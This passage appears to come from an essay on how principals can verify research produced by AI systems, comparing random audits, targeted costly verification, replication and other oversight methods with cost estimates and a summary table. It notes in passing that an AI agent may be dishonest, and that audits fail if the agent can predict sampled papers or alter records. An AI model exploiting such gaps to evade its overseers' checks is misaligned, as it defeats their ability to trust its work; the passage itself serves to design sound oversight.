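Sampling measures common faults, but it gives almost no protection against a single disastrous one. Suppose one of a million papers contains an error that would lead a company to release a dangerous AI system. A sample of 998 papers has about a 0.1% chance of including that paper, and a 0.03% chance of catching the error.

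If exactly one of a million papers contains a fault, an auditor whose checks never miss would have to examine 950,000 papers for a 95% chance of finding it. If each check catches only 30% of faults, checking every paper once gives a 30% chance. Reaching 95% would take nine independent checks of every paper, or nine million checks in total.

One rare fault may do much more harm than all the common ones combined. If 1% of a million papers each contain a fault that costs $10,000, the total is $100 million. A single fault that causes a $10 billion disaster is a hundred times worse, and finding nothing wrong in a sample of the papers gives almost no evidence about whether the rest contain one.

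OpenAI's October release is a milder example. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, and an auditor who checked 100 at random would have had about a 36% chance of including at least one of those three.

A principal can do better by checking research when somebody wants to rely on it. Most papers do no harm while nobody acts on them. If a decision to release an AI system depends on 50 papers, checking each one nine times would take 450 independent checks and cost about $288,000. This is the reasoning behind costly verification, which puts checks where a loss would be greatest. The checks must be independent, and reviewers who use the same AI model may all miss the same error. The principal must also know which papers the decision depends on, including those whose results the 50 papers rely on.

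Copies of one AI system tend to repeat the same mistakes, which gives auditors an advantage they lack with human scientists. After finding a fault once, an auditor can search all of the system's work for it. A fault in one biologist's paper is probably absent from other biologists' papers.

### Replication

Replication requires the least knowledge from the checker. Someone who can't follow the chemistry of a new battery can still charge it and see how long it lasts. Replication also requires few assumptions about the agent, since a dishonest result is as likely to fail to replicate as a mistaken one.

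Some claims about codes are just as easy to test. If an AI company says it can break a cipher, anyone can send it an encrypted message and wait for the answer. The lattice attack can't be tested this way because it needs a large quantum computer and more operations than anyone could ever run, so the cryptographers had to judge it by argument.

Sampling works for replication too, but each replication can be expensive. If replicating an experiment in mice costs $500,000, 299 replications would cost about $150 million. The 29 needed to detect a fault rate of 10% would cost $14.5 million, which a large funder could afford.

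Computer experiments cost much less to repeat than laboratory experiments, and an AI system can rerun its own overnight. But the system may make the same mistake each time, so a replication is useful only if somebody rewrites the code, preferably with a different model. Laboratory work will remain slow however fast AI systems write papers, and scientists' growing backlogs suggest that many laboratories are already falling behind.

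Nobody can replicate a test on a model that doesn't exist yet, so people would still have to rely on arguments to judge whether a safety result will hold for the next system.

The table compares the methods on the three questions.

| Method | How its cost grows | What it assumes about the agent | If the checker knows less than the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | With every paper | Experts can recognize its mistakes | Gets weaker as the gap widens |
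| Machine-checked proof | With computing time, plus expert time for each new statement | Nothing about its motives | Confirms the proof, but people must judge the statement |
| Intermediary body | With every result it takes on | The company shows it the bad news as well | Helps if it can recruit people who know more |
| Track record | With every new version | It works as well in use as in tests | Works if somebody could verify past results |
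| Penalties | With the checks needed to find faults | It, or its developer, has enough to lose | Fails for faults that nobody finds |
| Process rules | Slowly, if software keeps and compares the records | It cannot alter or avoid the records | Catches departures from a plan, but not a bad plan |
| Random audit | Hardly at all for common faults, but with every paper for a single grave one | It cannot predict which papers the auditor will pick | Only as good as each check |
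| Replication | With every finding repeated | Very little | Works if anyone can measure the result |
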